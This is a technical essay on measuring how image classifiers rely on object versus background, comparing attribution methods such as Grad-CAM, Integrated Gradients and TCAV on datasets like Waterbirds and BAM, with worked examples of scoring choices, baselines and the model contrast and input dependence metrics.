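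The background-only images still contain some information about the bird, however. The model answered "landbird" for 30.3% of the water scenes that had contained a landbird, but for only 2.7% of those that had contained a waterbird. These rates would be the same if no trace of the bird remained. The trace may be the outline of the filled area or a part of the bird that the segments missed. The 61.3% average therefore overstates what the background alone can provide.

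The bird alone provides enough information to classify most Waterbirds images. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports 96.7% accuracy when the true masks are used to isolate the bird, and 96.0% when the masks are chosen automatically. However, the automatic method uses the correct label to choose the mask, so it wouldn't work on images whose labels are unknown.

### Models that never trained on the planted link

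Vision-language models can name a bird's type without any training on Waterbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* measures 60.0% average and 31.5% worst-group accuracy for CLIP, and 64.1% and 38.0% for SAM 3, a segmentation model that finds whatever a text prompt names. Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, scores higher, at 86.5% and 70.6%, but it was prompted to ignore the background. Its accuracy dropped significantly without this instruction.

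Some of these errors may have causes other than reliance on context. CLIP may handle the words "landbird" and "waterbird" poorly because they are less common than species names. *SpurLens* (2025) also cautions that a model may do worse on pasted images because they look unnatural. It still found significant gaps in every multimodal language model it examined, and interprets them as signs of spurious correlations that the models had learned elsewhere.

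Corrections aimed at the background give somewhat better evidence. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) corrects CLIP's output for the influence of context and raises worst-group accuracy by an average of 32.3 points across several versions of the model. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains CLIP to ignore backgrounds, which raises its accuracy on landbirds from 76% to 94% but removes much of its ability to recognise scenes. Context was probably a large part of the problem in both cases. Some of the gain on landbirds could come from CLIP learning to recognise pasted birds, because the training images were composites too.

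### Reliance that accuracy cannot detect

Accuracy changes only when a different class comes out on top. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, instead define reliance on a cue as the fall in the predicted class's score when they remove the cue:

reliance = score with the cue − score without the cue.

A positive value means that the cue supported the prediction, even if the predicted label stays the same. For example, a waterbird classifier might label every test image correctly on either background, but its confidence might be much lower on land.

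A fall in one class's score can be misleading, because subtracting the same amount from every class's score changes neither the prediction nor the probabilities computed from the scores. With two classes, the tester can avoid this problem by using the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the other's.

Editing the image also has an advantage over editing the network's internal activity, because it removes the cue before its influence can spread. Wang and Lu replaced the activity at a cue's location, layer by layer, with the activity the same network produced when the cue was absent. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in the earlier layers but not in later ones, because the effect there no longer depended on that location alone.

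### Dividing one score between object and background

Four versions of an image are enough to divide a score between its two parts. Take an invented photograph of a waterbird on water, and let the score be the margin of "waterbird" over "landbird":

- bird and water together: 6
- bird alone: 4
- water alone: 3
- neither: 0

Removing the bird from the full image lowers the score by 3, and removing the water lowers it by 2. These add up to 5, one less than the 6-point difference between the full and empty images. Adding the bird alone to the empty image raises the score by 4, and adding the water alone raises it by 3. These add up to 7, one more than the difference. The sums don't match because the parts' contributions overlap, so how much each contributes depends on whether the other is already there.

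The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages over the possible orders. With two parts there are only two orders:

- object: ½ × [(4 − 0) + (6 − 3)] = 3.5
- background: ½ × [(3 − 0) + (6 − 4)] = 2.5

These do add up to 6. The overlap itself is the interaction, the score of the whole minus what the parts would give if their separate effects simply added up:

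6 − 4 − 3 + 0 = −1.

A negative interaction means that the parts are partly redundant, as when either is enough for a fairly confident answer. The interaction would be positive if the network needed both together. In an extreme case of redundancy, the full image, the bird alone and the water alone might all score 4. Removing either part would not change the score, so a deletion test would assign both zero importance, while each would have a Shapley value of 2.

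Ranking the two parts is easier than finding their exact shares. In the first example, the object's contribution is 1 higher than the background's whether the tester adds each part, removes it or averages the two results. In each case, the difference equals the score of the object alone minus the score of the background alone, or 4 − 3. The tester therefore needs the Shapley value only if the size of each contribution matters, not just the ranking.

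Accuracy would not show these differences, because the network classifies the full image, the bird alone and the water alone as "waterbird" and so scores 100% on all three. Converting the margins to probabilities gives 99.8%, 98.2% and 95.3%, which are also hard to tell apart because probabilities near 100% change little as the margin changes.

### What replaces the missing part

"Bird alone" isn't a complete description of an image, because something has to fill the rest of the picture. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a Shapley value requires a choice of reference for what is removed. Suppose that the scores above came from images with plain grey in place of the missing part. Other replacements could give the same network quite different scores, as in these invented examples:

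| Replacement | Both original parts | Original bird only | Original water only | Neither | Object's share | Background's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey for either part | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Land for the water, more of the scene for the bird | 6 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 4 | 5 |
| Land for the water, a landbird for the waterbird | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 | 8 | 4 |

In the second row, the background has a larger effect on the score than the object, although the network is the same. Land counts against "waterbird", so replacing water with land changes the score more than replacing water with grey. The bird is replaced only with more background, which is a neutral replacement. The third row replaces each part with its opposite, and the object again has the larger effect. These comparisons are all valid, but they measure different things. A tester who wants to know which part matters more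 should replace both parts in comparable ways and state what the replacements were.

A natural scene is more like the network's training images than a plain fill, but its content can also be evidence for a class. Wang and Lu favour matched images for their Waterbirds tests. They keep the bird fixed, remove or resample only the background using the dataset's own pasting procedure, and discard pairs with conspicuous editing marks or unintended changes elsewhere. If the original and resampled backgrounds both show water, the measured reliance on the background will be small for that image even if the network relies heavily on water.

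Lei You's audit of 72 models on ImageNet-9 illustrates how much the procedure can affect the result. It compares two images with the same object and different backgrounds, reveals both gradually from the same uninformative starting image, and records the difference between the model's scores at each stage. Changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%, while the part that agreed with the difference between the finished images barely changed. For pairs that the model scored almost identically once they were complete, the response during the reveal grew more than fourfold. Lei You calls this fragility and does not attribute it to a single cause, since strange-looking intermediate images and uncertainty near a decision boundary could both produce it. A tester who added up every change in the score would have counted it as reliance on the background.

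## Turning an attribution map into a ranking of object and background

Measuring reliance gives a tester two numbers for each image, one for the object and one for the background. An attribution map of a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 numbers, which the tester also has to reduce to two. Nearly every step of that reduction can change which region ranks higher.

### The region average

Yang and Kim reduce the map to an average for each region. They rescale the map so that its values run from 0 to 1, multiply it by a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and divide by the region's area:

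g = (sum of the rescaled attributions inside the region) ÷ (number of pixels in the region).

They then average g over all correctly classified images to get a single value, G, for each combination of method, model and kind of region. They leave out misclassified images so that they don't blame the attribution method for the classifier's mistakes.

Leaving out misclassified images has little effect in BAM, where both networks classify over 90% of the composites correctly, but it could have a large effect in Waterbirds. A network that follows the background misclassifies many of the unusual pairings because the background outweighs the bird. Averaging over only the remaining images could make the bird look more important than it is across the whole test set.

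### Mean or total

Ranking by mean attribution and ranking by total attribution can give opposite results. In an invented map, the object covers 20% of the pixels with a mean attribution of 0.30, and the background covers 80% with a mean of 0.10. The object ranks first by mean, with three times the background's value. If the whole image has an area of 1, the object's total is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 and the background's is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the background ranks first by total.

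The mean is a region's average attribution per pixel, and the total is the sum over all its pixels. The total is the fairer match for an experiment that removes the whole background, because all of the background's pixels are removed together. The mean would suit an experiment that removed patches of equal size from the object and the background.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the link between attribution totals and the effect of removal as a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if the attributions of any n features add up to the change in the class score when those features are removed. Integrated Gradients has it when the n features make up the whole image. None of the five methods compared in the paper has it for every n, unless the model behaves linearly.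 A region's total therefore only approximates the effect of removing that region, partly because the regions' contributions can overlap, as in the four-image calculation.

Ancona and colleagues tested the approximation by removing random sets of pixels and correlating the change in score with the summed attributions. Attributions found by blanking one pixel at a time fitted best for small sets, but the fit worsened as the sets grew. They recommend methods such as Integrated Gradients for capturing the joint effect of many pixels. An object or a background is also a large set, but its pixels are connected, so the result for scattered pixels may not carry over.

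Yang and Kim defend using the mean because they need only relative importance. This works for their own comparisons, which follow one region across two models or two images, because the region's area stays the same and so the mean and the total give the same order. It doesn't work for comparing the dog with the scenery in a single map, because their areas differ.

Even two rankings based on mean relevance can disagree if the means cover different pixels. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) measures the use of context by dividing the mean relevance outside an object's bounding box by the mean inside it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) uses the same ratio but averages only the pixels with positive relevance. Suppose every pixel in the box has a relevance of 0.2, a tenth of the pixels outside have 0.5 and the rest have −0.05. Over all pixels, the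 outside mean is 0.005 and the ratio is 0.025, which suggests almost no use of context. Over positive pixels only, the outside mean is 0.5 and the ratio is 2.5.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared several such scores with measured reliance. They collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, added noise to either the object or the background, and recorded each model's accuracy. They also scored Grad-CAM maps in five ways, including a comparison of the mean attribution in the two regions and the object's share of the total attribution. The difference between the accuracy lost to object noise and to background noise varied widely across models, but their maps overlapped the object outlines to a similar degree on average. Differences between models also changed from one score to another. Birds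 and ships did better on one score than on the others, which Moayeri and colleagues attributed to that score's bias towards small objects.

Region size also affects their noise test, because equal noise on every pixel disturbs a larger region more in total. They repeated the test with the total noise held fixed and found nearly the same trends. Region size is therefore unlikely to explain the mismatch with the maps, although they tried only one attribution method.

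### Positive and negative attributions

Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. The tester can keep the signs, set the negative scores to zero or take absolute values. In the invented image below, 20 object pixels score 0.2 each, 40 background pixels score 0.3 each and another 40 background pixels score −0.3 each.

| Treatment | Object mean | Background mean | Object total | Background total |
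|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs kept | 0.20 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Negative values set to zero | 0.20 | 0.15 | 4 | 12 |
| Absolute values | 0.20 | 0.30 | 4 | 24 |

The object ranks above the background by both mean and total attribution when the tester keeps the signs, but below it when the tester takes absolute values. If the tester sets negative values to zero, the order depends on whether they use the mean or the total.

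A signed total estimates a region's net support for the class, so it most closely matches the change in score when the region is removed. It also lets random errors cancel. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, found that Integrated Gradients was more reliable when summed over regions than at single pixels, and that some areas with high scores at individual pixels summed to nearly zero. Summing absolute values counts these errors as importance, and a large background accumulates more of them. However, a signed total of zero can hide strong evidence for and against the class within one region.

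For the plain gradient, the sign instead shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the class score. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, whose gradient may be negative when it is dark on a bright background and positive when it is white on a dark one. Absolute values therefore make more sense for the plain gradient. Yang and Kim kept only positive values because they were looking for false positives.

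A verbal description doesn't always make clear how a score handles the signs of attributions. Gevaert and colleagues call a segment's score its average attribution, but their formula adds up absolute values.

### Rescaling and capping

Rescaling puts different attribution methods on a common scale, but it also removes differences in overall strength between maps. If one network responds ten times as strongly as another to every part of an image, their rescaled maps will be identical.

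Rescaling can also reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose the dog's average attribution is 2 in network A's map, which peaks at 10, and 1 in network B's map, which peaks at 2. Dividing each map by its peak changes the averages to 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B.

Dividing a map by its peak value can't change the order of its regions. Shifting all the values so that the lowest is zero can change the order, because adding the same amount to every pixel raises the larger region's total more. In the signed row of the table above, adding 0.3 to every pixel changes the totals from 4 and 0 to 10 and 24.

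A few extreme pixels can make the rest of a rescaled map almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. This helps a viewer but can distort a ranking. In a map of 10,000 pixels, for example, 50 pixels on a bird's beak might have a value of 100 each, the bird's other 1,950 pixels zero, and the 8,000 background pixels 0.5 each. The totals are 5,000 for the bird and 4,000 for the background. The 99th percentile is 0.5, so capping cuts the bird's total to 25 and leaves the background's unchanged.

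### The score that the map explains

An attribution map explains one of the classifier's outputs, and the tester has to choose which one. Kapishnikov and colleagues computed maps for the class "cat" on a photograph of a cat and a dog. Integrated Gradients gave a positive total attribution inside the cat's bounding box and a negative total inside the dog's, but the plain gradient marked both animals regardless of the class chosen.

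Even for a fixed class, the raw score can mislead, as it can when measuring reliance. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. For example, suppose the "waterbird" logit is 2b + w and the "landbird" logit is 0, where b is the strength of the bird's features and w that of the water's, so the bird matters more. Adding 3w to both logits makes the "waterbird" logit 2b + 4w, so the water matters more, although every prediction stays the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce a pair of models like this.

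Here too, explaining the margin removes the problem. For more than two classes, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) subtracts the average over all classes. It then sets negative values to zero, which improved its localisation scores on two networks. Those scores are higher when a map concentrates on the target object, so they can't show whether the maps became more accurate about what the network relies on.

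### The baseline image

Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baseline (the reference image). In an example from Kapishnikov and colleagues that uses a black baseline, the bright surroundings of a black beetle get attribution but its centre does not.

The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Let a bird's brightness be b and the water's w, and let the "waterbird" score be 5(1 − b) + 2w. A black bird on white water has b = 0 and w = 1. With a black baseline, the bird gets an attribution of 0 and the water gets 2, while with a white baseline, the bird gets 5 and the water gets 0. Kapishnikov and colleagues use both baselines because a pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to 1, so no shade is at a disadvantage. Sarpong and Commey prefer a blurred or average image to a black one. They don't consider dependence on the baseline a fault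 in itself, since each baseline defines a different comparison.

The baseline should resemble whatever replaced the region when the tester measured reliance. If grey replaced the object, a grey baseline is the natural choice. In BAM, the original scene replaces the object, so the matching baseline is the scene without the object, but with that baseline the map cannot rank the two regions. The two images differ only inside the mask, so all the attribution falls on the object and sums to the change in score, while the background gets zero even if the network relies on it.

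### Grad-CAM near the object's edge

On a 224-pixel image, each cell of a 14-by-14 Grad-CAM grid is 16 pixels wide. An object a third as wide as the image, the smallest size in BAM, is less than five cells wide. Even if it filled a five-by-five square of cells, 16 of those 25 cells would lie along its edge.

Enlarging the grid to the size of the image spreads each cell's score over everything the cell covers. If a classifier uses only a bird's beak, and the beak fills 40% of the one highlighted cell, the other 60% of the attribution may fall on the background. The background then has a higher total than the bird, even though the classifier ignores the background. The mean is less affected because it averages the misplaced attribution over the background's whole area.

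One remedy is to score the edge separately. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) does this for images of plants by dividing each image into a core, a background and a boundary band, which is made by growing and shrinking the plant's outline by 6 pixels. For Grad-CAM, the band should probably be at least one cell wide, which would leave little of a small object in the core.

### Should the plain gradient match the effect of removal?

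The plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, whereas removing a region is a large change. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input, while a contribution is an amount of output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that together grow to 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar adds far more to the final capital when it goes into the second investment, but if someone put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributed $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

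This is a good reason not to call the gradient wrong when its result differs from removal's. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of method separately. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) considers the plain gradient and SmoothGrad unsuitable for explaining how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

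The gradient is worth testing against removal because someone who sees a bright dog in a gradient map is likely to conclude that the classifier needed the dog, and a test can show whether that conclusion is safe. Yang and Kim also argue that training with an object in every image makes the gradient small on that object, which is a reason to expect the right order in BAM. The argument is strongest when nothing placed in a region could ever change the score, because the gradient there is then exactly zero. But a zero gradient doesn't show that a region has no effect, because the score may have levelled off, as Sundararajan and colleagues note.

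So comparing the gradient with removal is a fair test of reading a gradient map as a map of reliance, but not of the gradient as a measure of sensitivity. For sensitivity, a tester could add very faint random noise to one region at a time. If the noise has standard deviation σ at every pixel, the score's standard deviation is approximately

σ × √(sum of the squared gradients in the region).

This also gives a principled way to reduce a gradient map to two numbers, and it is neither the mean nor the total.

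### What to report with a ranking

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It includes the exact output that the map explains, the baseline, and whether the values are signed, absolute, rescaled or clipped. A study that ranks object and background also needs to report where the mask came from, how its edge was treated, whether the scores are means or totals, which images were included in the average, and what replaced each region when reliance was measured. It needs to define its score as well as name it, because the same name can refer to different quantities. *Attribution Through the Decoder*, for example, uses "attribution mass ratio" for two quantities and warns readers not to compare them.

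Testers could remove much of the ambiguity by publishing, for each image, the areas of the object and background and the total positive and negative attribution in each, before any rescaling or capping. Readers could then calculate the signed, positive-only and absolute rankings, by mean or by total, and check whether the order changes.

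## Comparing two classifiers on the same image

BAM's main test compares the dog's attribution in the object classifier, which needs the dog, with its attribution in the scene classifier, which doesn't. Yang and Kim express this comparison as the model contrast score (MCS):

MCS = G(object classifier) − G(scene classifier),

where G is the object region's average attribution over correctly classified images. A method that puts the two classifiers in the right order has a positive score, and a higher score counts as better.

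### Methods that ignore the classifier

A method that gave every pixel zero attribution would pass a test that only required low attribution on a dog that is unimportant to the classifier, but its MCS is 0 − 0 = 0. A method that responds only to the image also has an MCS of zero. For example, an edge detector might give the dog an average attribution of 0.4 for both classifiers, so its MCS is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

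A method can still get a positive score without responding specifically to the dog. Suppose its attributions average 0.5 in every part of the object classifier's map and 0.2 in every part of the scene classifier's. Its MCS is 0.3, although it doesn't single out the dog in either map. Yang and Kim therefore computed a baseline for each method, using a random mask in place of the dog's. Here the baseline would also be 0.3, the same as the MCS. The relevant result is how far a method's MCS exceeds its own baseline.

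### How the methods scored

Yang and Kim computed MCS over 10,000 images for TCAV and for six methods that produce maps. TCAV scored highest, followed by Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, scored higher than the plain gradient. Changing the size and position of the objects made little difference. Yang and Kim published the scores as a bar chart rather than a table, so the order of the methods is clearer than the differences between their scores.

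TCAV produces no attribution map to average, so its MCS is the difference between the two networks' TCAV scores for the concept "dog". Yang and Kim learned the dog direction from 100 composites with dogs and 100 scenes without them. They computed a score at several layers of each network, dropped the layers that failed a significance test and averaged the remaining scores.

The reported TCAV baseline, computed with random directions instead of the dog direction, is −0.3. Random directions should favour neither network on average, so a baseline this far from zero suggests that the TCAV score can shift by a few tenths for reasons unrelated to any concept.

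### Scores on different scales

Taking a difference deals with methods that score everything zero, but it doesn't put methods on a common scale. Suppose one method gives the dog 0.42 in the object classifier and 0.18 in the scene classifier, and another gives it 0.08 and 0.02. Their contrast scores are 0.24 and 0.06, so the first method looks four times as good. But the first method's attribution to the dog is only 2.3 times as high in the object classifier as in the scene classifier, while the second method's is four times as high.

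Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, found this effect in real maps. They enlarged BAM to 53 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene, with about 2.6 million training images and 379,000 validation images. As in COCOShift, they kept only cut-outs that a trained model could recognise, here against plain black. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 and a ratio calculated from their two averages. Contrastive excitation backpropagation traces a class score back through the units that raised it, then subtracts a similar trace for "not this class".

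| Method | Object classifier | Scene classifier | MCS | Ratio | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 | 0.205 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 11.7 | 0.653 |
| Plain gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 | 0.310 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.6 | 0.285 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.9 | 0.301 |

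Grad-CAM has by far the highest MCS, but it also gives the dog more attribution than any other method does when applied to the scene classifier, for which the dog is irrelevant. Its maps have broad, smooth highlights, so after rescaling, their average is high in bright regions. The plain gradient's maps have a few bright pixels among many dark ones, so their regional averages stay low even when the contrast between networks is strong.

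Li and colleagues call Grad-CAM's advantage unfair. They instead measure the share of a map's attribution that falls on the object, and subtract the scene classifier's share from the object classifier's. The printed formula names the object classifier in both terms, which must be a misprint because the result would always be zero. By this measure, shown in the last column of the table, Grad-CAM ranks last on ResNet-50 but second on VGG16, an older network design, with 0.693. They attribute the difference to Grad-CAM's grid, which is 7 by 7 cells in their ResNet-50 and 14 by 14 in VGG16. With larger cells, more of the highlight extends past the object's edge.

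The share therefore penalises blurred edges, which are a different fault from ranking the classifiers wrongly. The plain ratio becomes unstable when the scene classifier's average is close to zero. For example, Guided Backpropagation has the lowest ratio on ResNet-50, but on VGG16 its scene average is only 0.009, and its ratio of 6.7 is higher than the plain gradient's 5.8.

Scale doesn't affect the sign of MCS, and all five methods have positive scores on both networks, so on average they all rank the two classifiers correctly. To compare methods without choosing a scale, a tester could count the images in which the dog gets more attribution in the object classifier than in the other one. This count would treat a tiny but consistent difference as a perfect result, so it should appear alongside the averages.

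### Concept scores and newer methods

TCAV uses yet another scale, on which a concept that always supports a class should score 1. A concept that the network ignores should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, which gives a TCAV score of 0.5 rather than 0. The ideal MCS for TCAV is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) uses this value as ground truth. An MCS of 0.45 would be close to ideal for TCAV but might not be for a map that runs from 0 to 1.

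Schrouff and colleagues also show that TCAV can overstate the importance of a concept. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was red or green, but colour was unrelated to the label, and the network classified every test image correctly. Its internal activity still encoded colour, and the colour concept had a significant TCAV score in two of the three layers. Colour had only a small effect on the output, but TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect.

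Their own method, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), keeps the size of the effect. It applies the idea of Integrated Gradients inside the network, adding up how much the output changes along the concept's direction between a baseline and the image. They tested it on BAM with ResNet-50 and the more recent EfficientNet-B3. As they used more example images to define a concept, MCS rose for ICS but did not rise consistently for TCAV. Comparing each method with itself in this way gives better evidence than comparing the two methods' scores directly, because the scores are on different scales.

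Schrouff and colleagues also made MCS stricter. They subtract the highest score that the concept gets for any class of the second network from the first network's score. Noise lowers this version of MCS. If an irrelevant dog's TCAV scores for ten scene classes scatter around 0.5, the highest might be 0.8, and the ideal MCS of 0.5 would shrink to 0.2. Values from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable, although both are called MCS.

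### What else differs between the two classifiers

BAM's two networks have different labels and have learned different features, and their maps explain different classes. Any of these differences can affect MCS.

The object classifier's map explains "dog" and the scene classifier's explains "bamboo forest", so a method that highlighted whatever matched the explained class would score well even if it were insensitive to how much each network relied on the dog. A tester can test the effect of the class separately by keeping the network and image fixed and changing only the class. Li and colleagues did this on ordinary photographs by correlating the maps for each network's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. The correlation was 0.99 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.52 for Integrated Gradients, 0.46 for the plain gradient and 0.01 for Grad-CAM. The change of class may therefore account for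 part of Grad-CAM's high MCS, but it can hardly contribute to Guided Backpropagation's.

*CASE* (2025) uses a similar check, in which a method fails if it highlights the same regions regardless of the label. It tests statistically whether the typical agreement between the maps for different labels exceeds a lenient threshold. This check needs no composite images or second network, but it can't show that a method tracks the classifier's reliance on context, because a map can change with the class and still highlight the wrong region.

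Differences in learned features could also raise Grad-CAM's score. Grad-CAM starts from the activity of the last convolutional layer, which probably responds more strongly to dogs in the object classifier than in the scene classifier, because detecting dogs did little to help the scene classifier during training. A map of this activity without gradients might therefore also be brighter on the dog in the object classifier. A tester could compute MCS for that map and credit Grad-CAM only with the amount by which its own score is higher.

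TCAV has a related difficulty. The dog direction may be less well defined in a network that doesn't need to recognize dogs, and the layers that pass the significance test may differ between the two networks. Part of the contrast could then come from how well each network represents dogs rather than how much it uses them.

### Adding the dog to one scene after another

In a second experiment, Yang and Kim compared networks that all had the same labels, so the maps could explain the same class for every network. They trained a scene classifier on each of the ten sets with dogs in 10% to 100% of the scene classes, then computed MCS between each network and the one trained on the 100% set. They measured each network's reliance on the dog by how much accuracy it lost on bamboo forests when they removed the dog.

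TCAV's contrast scores correlated best with this loss, followed closely by Grad-CAM's. Guided Backpropagation barely changed, and its maps showed the dog's edges for all ten networks.

Their accuracies with and without the dog give these losses:

| Scene classes with dogs | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, in points | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

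The first six networks lost about 18 points on average, and the last four lost none. Reliance on the dog stayed roughly level up to 60% and then disappeared, rather than declining step by step across the ten networks.

The differences among the first six accuracies may be mostly noise. The *BAM* software's page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists 100 test images of bamboo forests without dogs. If the accuracies came from a set of that size, one of 78% would have a standard error of about four points. Each setting also has only one trained network, and a second might have behaved differently.

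A gradual decline was not guaranteed, because the absence of a dog can also help a network identify the scene. In the released training sets, scenes without dogs contain no pasted objects. At 90%, only one kind of scene lacks a dog, so a network that made full use of this would mistake a bamboo forest without a dog for that scene. The actual network did slightly better without the dog. The sudden change after 60% may have occurred because the seventh scene to receive dogs looks much like a bamboo forest. Until that scene received dogs, removing the dog from a bamboo forest could shift the prediction towards it. Afterwards, the remaining scenes without dogs might have looked too different from a bamboo forest to be confused with it.

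The two-level pattern limits what the correlations can show. A method whose contrast score had one value for the first six networks and a lower one for the last four would have a correlation of 0.97 with the losses, while one whose score fell by equal amounts at every step would reach only 0.87. A high correlation therefore shows that a method separates networks that use the dog from networks that don't, but it is only weak evidence that the method can detect a moderate change in reliance.

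Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the response. If a method's score dropped from 0.012 to 0.010 after the sixth network, its correlation would again be 0.97, although no one could see the change in the maps. Yang and Kim's separate observation that most methods changed on a much smaller scale than TCAV and Grad-CAM is therefore useful, even though it brings back the problem of comparing scales.

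Small differences between the correlations mean very little. With ten roughly normally distributed data points, an observed correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98, so TCAV's slightly higher correlation than Grad-CAM's could easily be due to chance.

Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the test images, because PyPI lists 200 pictures of dogs in bedrooms for this test, whereas the paper used bamboo forests. If the released 10% network was trained on dogs only in bamboo forests, as the paper's was, a dog in a bedroom is evidence for the wrong scene. The dog's signed attribution for "bedroom" should then be negative, and a tester who keeps only positive values would record close to zero, even though the paper's 10% network relies heavily on the dog to classify bamboo forests.

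### A graded shortcut within every class

Researchers can also vary reliance by changing how often a cue appears within each class, rather than how many classes have it. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hide and Seek* with a solid block of colour in a fixed position, using a different colour for each class. They put the block in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of each class's training images, and trained a separate classifier at each of the 11 rates. The higher the rate, the better a classifier can do by relying on the block.

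They measured this reliance as

accuracy gap = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on images with blocks at the training rate.

The gap starts near zero and becomes increasingly negative as the classifier comes to depend on the block.

Tokas and colleagues averaged the size of the attributions to real concepts, whereas BAM's dog experiment scored attribution to the planted cue. They used 26 concepts for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and 103 for COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. As a classifier relies more on the block, the accuracy gap falls and its attributions to real concepts should shrink, so a good attribution method should show a positive correlation between the two.

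Hide and Seek compares its own method, which has the same name, with TCAV and three versions of a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. The Hide and Seek method finds the part of an image that shows a concept, covers it and records the change in the predicted probability. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model learns to imitate a classifier using only concept scores, and its weights give the importance of each concept. The three versions differ in the network that supplies the scores.

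| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Concept bottleneck, ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| Concept bottleneck, CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Concept bottleneck, SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Hide and Seek is the only method with a strong positive correlation on both datasets. TCAV, which did best in BAM, shows no statistically significant relationship on either. The two results are compatible, because detecting that a network uses a planted dog is a different task from detecting that it has stopped using real features. TCAV may also be poorly suited to this summary. If the averages used its ordinary score, the score for a concept that a network had stopped using would move towards 0.5 instead of zero.

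Hide and Seek has an advantage here because it edits images and observes the output, which is also how the accuracy gap is measured. It is therefore closer to a direct measurement of reliance than to an attribution map, and its success doesn't show that gradient-based methods could do the same.

The description of the test is also inconsistent. In the text, Tokas and colleagues say they correlated attribution with clean accuracy across four rates, but their results heading lists the accuracy gap across 11. Their significance levels are consistent with 11 data points and impossible with four. Clean accuracy and the gap should both fall as reliance on the block grows, but their correlations with attribution may differ.

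The 11 rates may not represent 11 distinct levels of reliance either. Even at 90%, a tenth of the training images lack the block, so learning real features still helps the classifier. At 100% it no longer helps, and the classifier's clean accuracy on CelebA collapsed. The attributions of the ResNet-18 concept bottleneck jumped at the same point, which Tokas and colleagues give as the reason for its correlation of −0.84. The network trained at 100% could strongly influence the other correlations too, and recomputing them without it would show how much.

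## Comparing two images under the same classifier

MCS needs two classifiers, but a person reading a heat map usually has only one. BAM's other two scores keep the classifier fixed and change the image. The tester adds an object that the classifier doesn't need for one score, and a patch designed to leave the output almost unchanged for the other.

### The input dependence rate

A scene classifier receives the same bamboo forest twice, once with a pasted dog and once without. The tester averages the attribution inside the dog's outline in both images, so in the second image the average covers the bamboo that the dog would have hidden. Dogs don't help to tell BAM's scenes apart, so this region should get less attribution when it contains the dog. The input dependence rate (IDR) is the share of pairs in which it does:

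IDR = (number of pairs with g(with object) < g(without object)) ÷ (number of pairs),

where g is the region's average attribution and the classifier labels the images correctly. If the region averages 0.30 with bamboo and 0.12 with the dog, the pair counts as correct. If the dog gets 0.35, the pair is a false positive, and Yang and Kim call 1 − IDR the false positive rate.

In their trial of 100 images, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest IDR. The chance level, measured with random masks, was 50%. They point out that the plain gradient also needs the least computation, since several of the other methods have to compute it anyway. They left out TCAV because it produces no map.

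A hundred pairs are enough to tell a good method from chance but not to separate two good methods. Suppose a method gets 82 pairs right. The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 100), or about 4 points, so the result is far above 50%. A second method that gets 75 right might be just as good. Since both methods score the same images, the comparison depends on the pairs where they disagree. If they disagree on 15 pairs and the first is right on 11 of them, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 12%. If they disagree on only seven pairs and the first is right on all of them, the probability is under 2%. Publishing the result for each pair would let readers make this comparison.

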